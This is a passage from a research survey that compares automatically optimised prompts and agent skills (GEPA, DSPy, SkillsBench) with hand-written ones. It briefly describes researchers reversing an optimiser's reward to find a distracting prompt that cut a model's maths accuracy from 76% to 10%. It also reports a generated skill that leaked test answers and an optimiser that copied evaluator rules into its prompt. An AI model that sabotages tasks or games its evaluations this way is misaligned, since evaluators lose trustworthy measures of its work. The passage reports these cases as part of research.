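4. A model receives the current prompt, the traces and the feedback, and writes a new prompt.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same three tasks. If the average score rises, the version joins the pool and GEPA scores it on all the validation tasks.

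At the end, GEPA returns the version with the highest average score on the validation tasks. The test in step 5 takes little compute but is noisy, because it uses only three tasks. Its main purpose is to avoid hundreds of validation runs on a bad prompt.

The meta-prompt in step 4 is only a few sentences long. It instructs the model to infer a detailed description of the task, include any general strategy that worked, and record niche facts about the subject, since the assistant may not have access to them later. These instructions help to explain the length of GEPA's prompts. The meta-prompt stays fixed throughout the search, whereas the Promptbreeder system also evolves its instructions for changing prompts.

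The feedback function is the most important thing a person supplies. For the two-document question-answering system, Agrawal and colleagues wrote one that lists the relevant documents the program has yet to find. For a test of instruction following, their function lists the constraints that the answer met and those it broke. Such feedback gives the model much more information than a mark of 0 or 1. GEPA can also use any explanations that human graders gave for their marks.

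Feedback can also add knowledge that neither the model nor the seed prompt contained. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote code for a new type of AMD processor. When the code failed, the feedback function used the error message to find relevant passages in the technical manuals. The search in effect copied useful parts of these hand-written manuals into a generated prompt template, so the agent no longer had to consult them while it worked. That template raised the average use of the chip's vector units from 4.25% to 26.85%.

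### Why the best average is not enough

A simple search that always edits the prompt with the highest average score can use all its runs refining one approach and never develop a better one. GEPA instead keeps every prompt that is best on at least one validation task, unless another prompt dominates it by doing at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

Suppose the calendar agent has three candidate prompts and three validation tasks. Each score is the share of hidden tests that the repaired program passes.

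| Prompt | Leap-year bug | Time-zone bug | Repeating-event bug | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Prompt A has the best score on the first two tasks and prompt B on the third, so GEPA keeps A and B. It drops C, which is not the best at anything, although C has a higher average than B. The probability that GEPA edits a surviving prompt k next is

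P(k) = f_k / Σ_j f_j

where f_k is the number of tasks on which k has the best score. A therefore has a probability of 2/3 and B of 1/3. B is a poor prompt overall, but it may contain a useful instruction about repeating events. If the next edit starts from B, it can keep that instruction and repair the rest.

GEPA also has an optional merge step for programs with several prompts. If one version has improved the first prompt and another has improved the second, merging takes the better prompt from each. Merging raised the average score with GPT-4.1 Mini by about one point but lowered it with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, by more than two. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the loss to merging at the wrong time, since they used the same merge settings for both models.

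Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's selection rule with alternatives on four tasks, using Qwen3 8B. The average gain over the seed prompts was 12.4 points with GEPA's own rule, 6.1 when the search always edited the best prompt, and 5.1 with beam search. In a later experiment, *GEPA-Curator* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller benefit from the full method over a greedy version that keeps only one line of descent. On tasks in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the agent succeeded 82.8% of the time with the full method and 82.5% with the greedy one. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the scores were 38.0% and 37.4% on the normal test set, and 27.8% and 23.9% on a harder one. Keeping specialised prompts can therefore help a lot, but the benefit depends on the tasks and models.

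### GEPA against other optimisers and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with other prompt optimisers and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times, then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The table gives average scores over six benchmarks, which cover question answering, fact checking, instruction following, privacy and mathematics.

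| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA beat MIPROv2 on all six benchmarks with both models, using roughly the same number of runs. It also produced shorter prompts, because MIPROv2's worked examples take up a lot of space. Optimising the prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 with GEPA and $76 with MIPROv2.

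GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks, although it used between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs on each and GRPO used 24,000. Its largest lead was on HotpotQA, where it raised the score from 42.3 to 62.3, while GRPO reached 43.3. GRPO did better on AIME 2025, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, scoring 38.0 to GEPA's 32.0. A plausible reason is that hard mathematics leaves less room for improvement than document search.

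GEPA had more information to learn from than GRPO, because it received written feedback, such as the names of missing documents, while GRPO received only scores. Agrawal and colleagues see this as an advantage of learning through language, and it is one when good feedback exists. But the results do not show that prompt search would beat GRPO on a task that offered only a pass or a fail. TextGrad had access to the same feedback as GEPA, apart from some adaptation of the comments on individual prompts, so GEPA's six-point lead over TextGrad is better evidence for the search method.

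Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini. They raised its average score by 9.0 points, more than MIPROv2 did by optimising for GPT-4.1 Mini directly. Instructions about the task can apparently carry over between models, although formatting choices often don't.

GEPA optimizes prompts for whatever score it is given, including a harmful one. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward to search for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail, and required each prompt to leave the task unchanged. The resulting prompt mixed trivia about honey and dolphins into the ordinary instructions and cut accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

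Companies can apply automatic search to some templates and leave others to people. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe such a division at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. Experts in each area of support revise the agent's prompts in small, separate parts, and GEPA optimises the judge prompts that score conversations. Human ratings give the search a clear target. To check whether two judges are consistent, Gupta and colleagues use Cohen's kappa:

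κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of conversations on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two judges agree on 90% of conversations and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. Correcting for chance keeps κ low when a judge appears reliable only because nearly every conversation gets the same verdict.

### Choosing which tasks to learn from

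It seems natural to give an optimiser as many training tasks as possible. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, show that this can make it harder to find a good prompt. Their explanation starts with a single question and N candidate prompts. Let p_n be the probability of a correct answer with prompt n, and p̄ the average of these probabilities. If the model answers M times with each prompt, the expected variance of the measured scores is

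E[Var] = ((N − 1)/N²) Σ_n p_n(1 − p_n)/M + (1/N) Σ_n (p_n − p̄)²

The first term is noise from the model answering differently each time, and it shrinks as M grows. The second term measures real differences between the prompts, which an optimiser needs to detect.

Real differences between prompts can cancel out when scores are averaged over several questions. For example, prompt A might have a success rate of 0.8 on one question and 0.4 on another, while prompt B has 0.4 and 0.8. On either question alone, the second term is 0.04. Averaged over both questions, each prompt scores 0.6 and the term is zero. The optimiser then has no basis for choosing between the prompts, however often it runs them.

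The p1 method therefore selects a small set of questions on which the candidate prompts really differ. It estimates the total variance for each possible set, subtracts the estimated noise and keeps the set with the largest remainder. By default, the set contains two questions. The method then uses reinforcement learning to train the weights of a prompt-writing model, while the model that answers the questions stays fixed. The meta-prompt is short, and for mathematics it includes the line "Instruct the model to think and reason like a human."

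Gao and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics, using 30 questions from AIME 2024 for training, and on IFBench, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | AIME 2025 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.0 | 35.0 |
| GEPA | 46.9 | 39.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on all training questions | 47.2 | 39.5 |
| p1, best set of questions | 54.0 (2 questions) | 37.4 (16 questions) |

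The prompt learned from two AIME questions also raised the score on AIME 2026 from 54.4 to 62.2 and helped a larger Qwen model. But the choice of pair mattered, as the prompt learned from another highly ranked pair scored only 50.1 on AIME 2025. Training on a single question raised the training score but brought little or no gain on new questions. On IFBench, a prompt that helps with one request tends to help with others, so there was less to gain from filtering and more to lose from discarding examples.

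GEPA failed on AIME here, but in the original experiments it gained almost five points with Qwen3 8B and ten with GPT-4.1 Mini. Those experiments used other models and 90 earlier problems, divided between training and validation. In the newer experiment, GEPA's prompt contained detailed advice about a particular kind of geometry problem, which Gao and colleagues interpret as memorising the training set. GEPA's meta-prompt includes a request for niche facts, which is more useful in a search for documents than in a mathematics competition where every problem is new.

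Yu and colleagues address a different difficulty, that a failure may have nothing to do with the prompt. Suppose a shopping agent fails because the purchase button on a website is temporarily broken. A model that reads the trace may add an instruction to buy the item another way, which will mislead the agent once the button works again. To measure the effect, the team mixed tasks that GEPA could learn to solve with other tasks. GEPA reached near-perfect accuracy when the other tasks were easy, but peaked at 12 tasks out of 16 when they were impossible or had inconsistent scoring.

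GEPA-Curator adds a model, the curator, that reads each task's history before a round of learning. It can skip tasks that the agent always solves, tasks that fail for reasons outside the prompt, and tasks for which similar runs received different verdicts. A skipped task can return later, since a change to the prompt may break something that used to work. When a task has just failed, the curator can also retrieve an earlier successful run of it. The model that rewrites the prompt can then compare the two runs to look for the cause of the failure.

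In the main experiments, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, carried out the tasks and a stronger model improved its prompt. These are the success rates on held-out tasks.

| Tasks | Model that improves the prompt | Seed | GEPA | GEPA-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four websites in WebArena | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Four websites in WebArena | Claude Opus 5 | 73.1% | 79.5% | 84.5% |
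| AppWorld, normal test set | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.9% | 38.0% | 58.7% |
| AppWorld, normal test set | Claude Opus 5 | 8.9% | 52.9% | 68.8% |

On AppWorld, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Claude Opus 5 as the improver added 15 points under plain GEPA. Keeping Gemini but curating the tasks added 21 points.

Much of the benefit of curation was achieved without a model's judgement. Yu and colleagues tried a rule that skips a task for one round of training after three successes in a row, and for three rounds after three failures. Combined with the most recent successful run of each failed task, this rule scored 52.0% on AppWorld, about two thirds of the way from greedy GEPA's score to the full curator's. Counting successes worked less well on GitLab, where a model judges the agent's work and its verdicts can be inconsistent. Inconsistent verdicts can make an ambiguous task look like a difficult one,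 and telling the two apart requires reading the traces.

The curator makes each run of the search more expensive but reduces the number of runs needed. Yu and colleagues tested a cheaper version of GEPA-Curator, stopping it before it cost more than GEPA. It still beat GEPA on seven of eight test sets, with an average lead of 10.1 points across all eight. People wrote all the seed prompts that these searches started from.

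## Generated and hand-written prompts compared on single tasks

Few experiments directly test whether a generated prompt is better than one a capable person would have written with the same effort. Beating the seed prompt shows only that the seed had room for improvement, and many papers use a "manual" baseline of a sentence or two that nobody tuned. In *GFlowPO* (2026), for instance, the manual prompts are short task descriptions, while the generated ones contain rules that the search inferred from training examples. A person who had studied those examples might have written the same rules.

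### What a fair comparison needs

The human author should be skilled and should have the same labelled examples, failed runs and information about how the evaluator scores as the search, along with a comparable amount of time. Writing a prompt by hand before seeing any results is the equivalent of a model's one-pass generation.

Generated and hand-written prompts should be compared on the same model. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA optimised a prompt on DeepSeek-V3.2 and raised that model's score on algebra questions from 92% to 100%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, a hand-written prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning did better than GEPA's. This ranking is tentative because the scores move in steps of 2.8 points, which suggests that each score is based on only about 36 answers.

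The comparison also needs held-out tasks and enough of them. Suppose two prompts each succeed about 70% of the time, and a researcher tests each on its own random sample of 100 tasks. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. By the usual 95% standard, one prompt would have to lead by about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about 670 tasks per prompt.

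Testing both prompts on the same tasks takes fewer runs for the same precision, because only the tasks on which their results differ affect the measured difference between them. If two equally good prompts get different results on a share d of n tasks, the standard error of the difference in their scores is √(d/n), which is 3.2 percentage points for d = 0.1 and n = 100. The reduction in runs can be large, since tasks usually differ from each other far more than prompts do. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 combinations of prompts through two-agent pipelines. Question difficulty accounted for 19% to 91% of the variance in scores, while each agent's prompt always accounted for less than 1%.

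A comparison also has to allow for luck in the search. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce if none of k candidates were really better than the seed:

lucky gain ≈ (σ/√n) × √(2 ln k)

Here n is the number of validation tasks and σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between candidate and seed. The formula is useful but rough, since it treats the candidates as independent. SkillOpt, a system that optimises a skill document through small edits, made 20 attempts on 50 mathematics problems with σ = 0.24, so luck alone could produce a gain of about 8 points. The observed gain was 6 points, and it shrank to 0.4 on held-out problems. In a similar test, GEPA had only three candidates and 100 problems, so luck would explain about 3.4 points. It gained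 6 points and kept most of them on new problems.

Repeated runs should cover the search as well as the final prompt, because the same search can produce a good prompt in one run and a bad one in another. Held-out tasks should also differ in subject from the ones used in the search. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 500 test tasks that shared no topic with the search tasks. The optimised prompt raised the average reward on them from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 validation tasks. It did worse than the seed prompt on 147 of the 500.

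Finally, the score has to cover everything the prompt is meant to do. A hand-written prompt often includes requirements that the score doesn't measure, such as citing sources or answering in a fixed format. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) fixed their analysis plan in advance and then ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on HotpotQA. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points, but the validity of citations worsened by 11 to 42 points, a fault that could break a working product and that a comparison of accuracy alone would have missed. This happened mostly because the optimised prompts led the model to reason before producing the required output, and under a limit of 200 tokens (word pieces), between 14% and 47% of responses ended before any answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the damage almost vanished and accuracy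 rose further.

### Early comparisons with human authors

Before 2023, researchers mostly compared automatic prompts with ordinary training rather than with human prompts. *Revisiting Automated Prompting* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic prompts with manual ones on RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that fills in missing words. A typical manual template for judging the tone of a sentence added "It was" and a blank after the sentence. One of the two automatic methods, AutoPrompt, inserted ten trigger words found by a numerical search. The other replaced the template's words with adjustable numbers.

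Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compared manual and automatically generated prompts on six datasets, with four amounts of training data each, and ran every combination five times. Manual prompts scored highest in 13 of the 24 settings and second highest in eight. AutoPrompt sometimes failed badly. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 examples per class, it scored 42%, while the manual prompt scored 74%. The researchers call manual prompting more robust, although its scores also varied widely with very little data. In spam detection with eight examples per class, it averaged 68% with a standard deviation of 12 points.

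The manual prompts were simple, and the team picked them by testing four to six candidates. The result is therefore little evidence about prompts written by experts. It is even less evidence about current search methods, because every method in the experiment also retrained the model's weights, and neither automatic method had a language model write instructions, unlike APE, OPRO and GEPA.

Researchers disagree about the wider lesson. In *Automating Tools for Prompt Engineering* (Communications of the ACM), Ilia Shumailov, one of the study's authors, recommends using language models to optimise prompts that people have written. Rick Battle, an engineer at VMware, would leave the prompts to automated systems and have people write good test examples. Battle's team found that generated prompts beat human ones on school mathematics, but the human prompts relied on encouraging phrases such as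 "This will be fun", which are a poor substitute for expertise.

*The Prompt Report* contains a rarer kind of evidence, a step-by-step record of an expert at work. The task was to find posts in an online support forum that expressed entrapment, a feeling of having no way out that helps to predict a suicidal crisis. The expert, who was the survey's lead author and had written a widely used guide to prompting, received a short description of the concept and 121 labelled posts. Another 100 posts were for testing. The measure was F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged posts that are relevant) and recall R (the share of relevant posts that the model flags):

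F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Over 47 steps and about 20 hours, the expert raised F1 on the development posts from zero, when the model's replies were not in the required format, to 0.53. Some of this progress was accidental. The expert had mistakenly pasted a background email into the prompt twice, and removing the second copy lowered F1 to 0.45.

DSPy then ran a search of 16 iterations, starting from the same description of entrapment. The best resulting prompt contained 15 labelled posts and one generated example with reasoning. It scored 0.548 on the test posts, much better than the expert's prompts. The survey also reports on a DSPy prompt that a person had slightly modified, and concludes that automation combined with human revision worked best.

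The comparison involved a real expert, but it was uneven because the expert and DSPy used different versions of GPT-4. The expert had also told the model to count only explicit statements of entrapment, which turned out to be wrong because clinical specialists recognise implicit ones too. DSPy did not use that instruction. Talking to a specialist might have corrected the error sooner than any search. The test was also small. DSPy's precision of 0.385 and recall of 0.952 correspond to finding 20 of 21 relevant posts with 32 false alarms, so a single post changes recall by about five percentage points.

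### Recent comparisons with engineered prompts

Giummarra and colleagues tested a hand-engineered prompt alongside a one-line prompt and the outputs of GEPA and SkillOpt. On 250 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 85.2% with the one-line prompt and 90.8% with GEPA's prompt. With Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA raised the score from 82.8% to 90.4%.

Both gains are over the one-line prompt, which is also the baseline in the paper's main statistical tests. They do not show whether GEPA beat the engineered prompt, which a person wrote by standard practice and the team used unchanged. On 500 questions from HotpotQA, GEPA improved neither model, and for Qwen it returned the seed unchanged. In an earlier pilot experiment, the team started both optimisers from a hand-tuned prompt, and neither found anything better. The team then switched to one-line seeds to leave room for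 improvement. The pilot is the more relevant result for anyone who already has a carefully tuned prompt, although failing to improve one prompt does not prove that no better one exists.

At Nubank, GEPA's prompts clearly beat people's first drafts. Gupta and colleagues report that optimisation raised one judge prompt's agreement with human specialists on support conversations from 58% to 73%. A second manual prompt reached 69%, below the 78% from giving every conversation the most common verdict, and optimisation raised it to 89%. They call the manual versions starter prompts, so the specialists could probably have written better ones after studying the errors.

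Some gains credited to search may instead come from the human-written framework that runs it. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025) compares a carefully written manual prompt with DSPy programs. In one use case, the DSPy program did better than the manual prompt even without optimisation. The wording and structure that the framework adds must explain that part of the difference.

### Chess puzzles

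*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent experiments and one of the easiest to score. It divides 1,118 puzzles equally into training and test sets. A model receives the position and a list of legal moves, and solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the reference solution. The experiment ran each of six prompt optimisers three times on each of eight models. One optimiser could not run on one of the models, which left 141 runs.

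The starting prompt was "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The team chose a plain prompt to see what each optimiser could add, so the results do not show whether an optimiser can write a better prompt than a chess player who knows how to write prompts. The table gives average accuracy on the 559 test puzzles.

| Model | Tokens per answer with the plain prompt | Plain prompt | Best optimised prompts | Significant gain |
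|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3% | 33.9% (SIMBA) | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.5% | 16.3% (GEPA) | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | 8.5% | 10.4% (GEPA) | Yes |
| Jev 1.13 | Picks a move, writes no text | 7.3% | 9.3% (GEPA) | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.6% | 12.3% (GEPA) | No |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12 | 5.8% | 5.9% (SIMBA) | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8,227 | 31.9% | 32.7% (SIMBA) | No |
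| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7% | 31.5% (GEPA) | No |

The figures slightly overstate how well the optimisers do, because the table shows only the best of up to six, chosen by test score. The significance tests also don't correct for the number of comparisons. With more than 40 comparisons, about two would pass by chance, but 14 did, so some of the gains are real. Apart from Flash Lite's 7.6-point gain, they are small.

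No optimiser was best for every model. GEPA had the highest median gain, but it added less than a point to the score of Flash Lite, the model that responded most to the other methods. A method that only adds solved examples to the prompt raised Flash Lite's score by six points and lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%. The two models that wrote long answers before choosing a move did not improve significantly. They may already have been doing the analysis that a better prompt would elicit. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o Mini did not improve either, although their answers were short.

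Lesort and colleagues also tested whether the puzzle prompts helped the models play games. In short games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, the optimised prompts did not reduce how much the average move weakened the player's position by a statistically significant amount. Unlike puzzles, ordinary positions often contain no tactic, so advice to look for forcing moves is less useful there.

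### Tests against plain prompts on other tasks

Optimised instructions brought no average gain in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*. The experiment tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 200 questions from each of six datasets. A plain prompt for each task averaged 74.5%. Optimised prompts averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%, depending on how many examples the search used. Prompts with fixed examples averaged up to 77.8%, and prompts with the five most similar examples retrieved for each question averaged 78.3%. The difference between the best and second-best methods was not statistically significant on any dataset.

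The search ran for only three iterations, and its instructions may have ruled out the best improvement. For the mathematics questions, the plain prompt told the model to output only the letter of the answer, and the meta-prompt required revisions to keep the output format. This left little room for a revision to ask the model to work out the answer first, as the optimised prompts did in Han and Kim's experiment. A person who could change the format might have done better with one sentence.

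Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested six optimisation methods, giving each about 100 candidate prompts and 20 training questions per task. On Claude Haiku 4.5, 49% of the 72 runs ended with a prompt that scored lower than a plain prompt on 100 held-out questions. The methods that repeatedly revised their prompts also overfitted, with training scores up to 5.6 points above test scores.

The failures were unevenly spread across the four tasks. All six methods beat the plain prompt on HelpSteer2, which requires the model to evaluate text against a rubric and give the result in a structured format. The best method raised the score from 68.0 to 74.8. Claude could already produce the structured format but did not do so by default. On the other three tasks, which accept ordinary prose, the best methods gained 0.6 to 1.1 points.

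### Why a gain may not carry over

A prompt that works well for one model or task can worsen performance on another. In the chess experiment, Flash Lite's best prompt lowered the accuracy of five of the seven other models. The prompt found for Jev, one of the weakest models, raised the accuracy of all the other seven. With it, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.6%, higher than the best score from any search on DeepSeek itself. Of the 49 transfers between models, 31 raised average accuracy and 16 lowered it.

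Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for an explanation in the individual edits. They collected 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from DSPy searches and another 17,708 from TextGrad and GEPA, covering five models and 11 benchmarks. For each kind of edit, they compared the change in accuracy between pairs with that edit and pairs without it, weighting the pairs so that both groups started from similar prompts. The baseline was always the previous version in the search, so the study doesn't compare generated prompts with expert ones.

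Four associations in the DSPy data survived a correction for testing many combinations.

| Edit | Tasks | Associated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Arithmetic | −10.3 points |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |
| Redundant or irrelevant information | Last letters | −6.0 |
| Prompts to monitor one's own reasoning | Last letters | +6.2 |

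An optimiser that adds many reminders could therefore help on one benchmark and hurt on another, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best. The arithmetic result comes mainly from one dataset, where 64 such edits coincided with a drop of 28 points. On the other arithmetic dataset, 14 edits coincided with a drop of two points. Models already solved about 97% of the arithmetic problems, so an edit could lower the score much more than raise it. Optimisers may also add reminders when a prompt is already doing badly, in which case the reminders would be a result of the low scores rather than their cause.

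Gong and Wen checked whether asking for step-by-step reasoning was itself harmful. They wrote a structured instruction by hand, with a marker for the final answer, and tried it on 25 school mathematics problems with a small Qwen model. The score rose from 28% to 60%. With a weak model and a plain starting prompt, one hand-written instruction had a larger effect than most of the searches described above.

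### The headroom account

These mixed results fit a common explanation. A search helps when a model fails because it lacks a procedure or uses the wrong format, and not when it lacks knowledge. Giummarra and colleagues define headroom H as

H = s_max − s_base

where s_base is the score with the current prompt and s_max is the best score that any change of text could achieve with the same model and evaluator. A good human prompt raises s_base and leaves s_max where it was, so it reduces the gain available to a search. This would explain why optimisers beat one-line prompts much more easily than tuned ones.

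In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tried to separate the kinds of failure. Their main model was qwen3.8-flash, which reasons before it answers. They compared a plain prompt, a hand-written one whose author the paper does not describe, and prompts from several kinds of search, including GEPA. On three business-style tasks, the hand-written prompt scored within 0.2 points of the plain one, and GEPA made no real difference on the task where they compared it.

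One test of missing knowledge used 90 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the plain prompt scored about 10%. Six prompts each produced two or three correct answers on the 30 held-out problems. GEPA had learned rules about chemical notation, among other things, but these did not help with new questions. A second round with 100 problems found no significant difference between GEPA and the plain prompt. On 190 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, five prompts scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and GEPA rejected every revision it tried in 28 rounds.

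Two or three correct answers out of 30 are too few to tell prompts apart. The result on 190 questions is more informative, but the standard error for two independently tested prompts would still be about 3.6 points. It is evidence against a large gain but doesn't rule out a small one. By default, the searches also had only five examples to learn from and eight for validation, far fewer than in most GEPA experiments.

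The same paper reports an exception on a financial analysis task, where GEPA raised the score of another model, gpt-6, from 0.70 to 0.84. A different search and the hand-written prompt had barely changed the score. Part of GEPA's gain came from copying the evaluator's rules into the prompt, and when Yang and Li deleted that part, the score fell to 0.81. The rest came from clearer instructions about the order of calculations and the meaning of accounting terms. A task can therefore have room for improvement even when one search method finds almost none.

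### How well the account fits other results

HelpSteer2 supports this account most clearly, because the model had the ability and lacked only an instruction about format. On MATH-500, Giummarra and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's gain mainly to giving complete answers in a form the evaluator could read. Qwen, however, gave more correct answers among the responses it completed, so a procedure or strategy must have improved. In chess, Flash Lite's winning prompts were about 78% examples and 22% chess advice, with no added formatting instructions, so format was not the main factor there either. The gains came mostly on puzzles rated below 2200. The model still failed most harder puzzles, as the account would predict if they demand more skill than the model has.

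A prompt can still supply missing knowledge if the search or the human author has access to it. GEPA's prompt for AMD processors drew on technical manuals, and the hand-written skills in SkillsBench supplied addresses and code. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, the optimiser worked from only a few failed questions, and each new question needed different facts.

Prompts can also affect whether answers exceed the output limit. In Han and Kim's experiment, the optimised prompts caused many of the cut-off answers by eliciting more reasoning than the limit allowed. Yang and Li, however, found that with a limit of 150 tokens, every prompt they tried scored close to the minimum.

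Gong and Wen found that headroom hardly predicted improvement across their DSPy pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.047, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They measured headroom as one minus the starting accuracy, which counts every failure, including those that no instruction could fix. The result refutes the simpler idea that low scores leave an optimiser more to gain. It also appears to contradict the account, but it does not test H, which nobody can measure directly because s_max is unknown.

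That makes the account easy to defend after the fact, since any failed search can be attributed to a lack of headroom. On HotpotQA, for example, optimisers gained more than 20 points in Han and Kim's experiment and in the original GEPA work, but nothing in Giummarra and colleagues' experiment. Giummarra and colleagues gave the models the relevant passages along with some distracting ones, while the program in the GEPA work had to find the documents itself, so the optimiser could improve how it searched. This difference is a plausible explanation, but it was proposed after the results were known.

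To predict whether a prompt search will succeed before running it, Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose generating 10 to 20 candidate prompts and scoring them on 20 held-out questions, which takes about ten minutes and costs $5. If the best candidate beats the plain prompt by more than two points, they recommend optimising. The test correctly separated HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks on Claude, but four tasks is a small sample, and on Amazon's Nova Lite only one of the six methods improved the HelpSteer2 score. Luck alone could also easily give the best of 20 candidates a two-point lead on 20 questions. Scoring that candidate again on a few hundred new questions, alongside the best hand-written prompt, would give a more reliable answer.

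## Generated and hand-written skills and context files compared

Skills and context files are harder to write well than most task prompts. They are longer, and an agent may use the same file for months on tasks its author never saw. Most comparisons of generated and hand-written skills use SkillsBench, so this section starts with its results.

### What curated skills add

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each task with skills that human contributors wrote or selected. The latest version has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance, cybersecurity and office work. Automatic tests determine whether an attempt passes. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them.

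All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and 25.7 points (GLM 5.1). Strong agents have fewer failures left to remove, so Li and colleagues also report a normalised gain:

g = (p_skills − p_none) / (1 − p_none)

Here p_skills and p_none are the pass rates with and without skills. Skills raised the pass rate of Codex with GPT-5.5 from 46.8% to 66.5%, so g = 0.197/0.532 = 0.37, which means they removed 37% of its failures. The average g across the 18 combinations was about a quarter.

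The skills helped most with specialist procedures. The skill for a flood-risk task specifies the standard probability distribution used by US government hydrologists and the function calls for fitting it. The average pass rate on that task rose from 1.9% to 68.5% with the skill. The average gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models' training already covers most of the methods.

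Short and medium-length skills raised the average pass rate by about 20 points, while the longest skills, used in five tasks, raised it by less than one. Skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Some of these skills prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.

The benchmark's design favours hand-written skills. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and used only skills in the top quarter on their quality score. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The gain of 16.6 points is therefore the effect of good skills on tasks where skills make a difference.

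### Skills written in one pass

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills, using two sessions for each task. In the first, an agent received the task without its curated skills, along with Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill that explains how to write skills. The agent was told to write reusable skills for this type of task without solving the task itself. In the second, a fresh agent attempted the task with only the new skills. The researchers used the benchmark's tests only for the final scoring, so this counts as one-pass generation.

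| Agent | No skills | Skills written in one pass | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with the generated skills than with no skills. To find out why, the team audited a dozen attempts, most of them chosen because results differed widely between conditions.

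Many agents never opened the new skills. Of the 12 audited attempts by Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 contain no sign that the agent listed, read or mentioned them.

In Claude Code, the session that wrote skills and the session that solved the task shared a single trial, so the first could use up the time for the second. On a task to convert a 3D scene into separate files, the trial ended before the second session had produced anything. The first session had already made a correct file but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task.

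When an agent did use a generated skill, a mistake in it could decide the result. One task asks for the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The generated skill gave the scan's units as millimetres, with no caveat, and included a script to convert them. In both attempts, the agent ran the script without question and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill includes a warning against assuming millimetres. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the task itself was ambiguous.

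Generated skills had their most striking success on a task about fixing a web page whose layout jumps around. Claude Code passed every attempt with the generated skill and none with the curated one. But the generated skill contained leaked answers. It named the faulty components and listed every identifier that the tests checked, so it would be of little use on another web page.

The audit doesn't fully explain the results. A skill cannot lower an agent's score if the agent never opens it, so bad content probably did not cause most of the 11-point losses for Codex and Gemini CLI, unless the audited attempts were unusual. Missing runs could account for at most about three points of the Gemini CLI loss.

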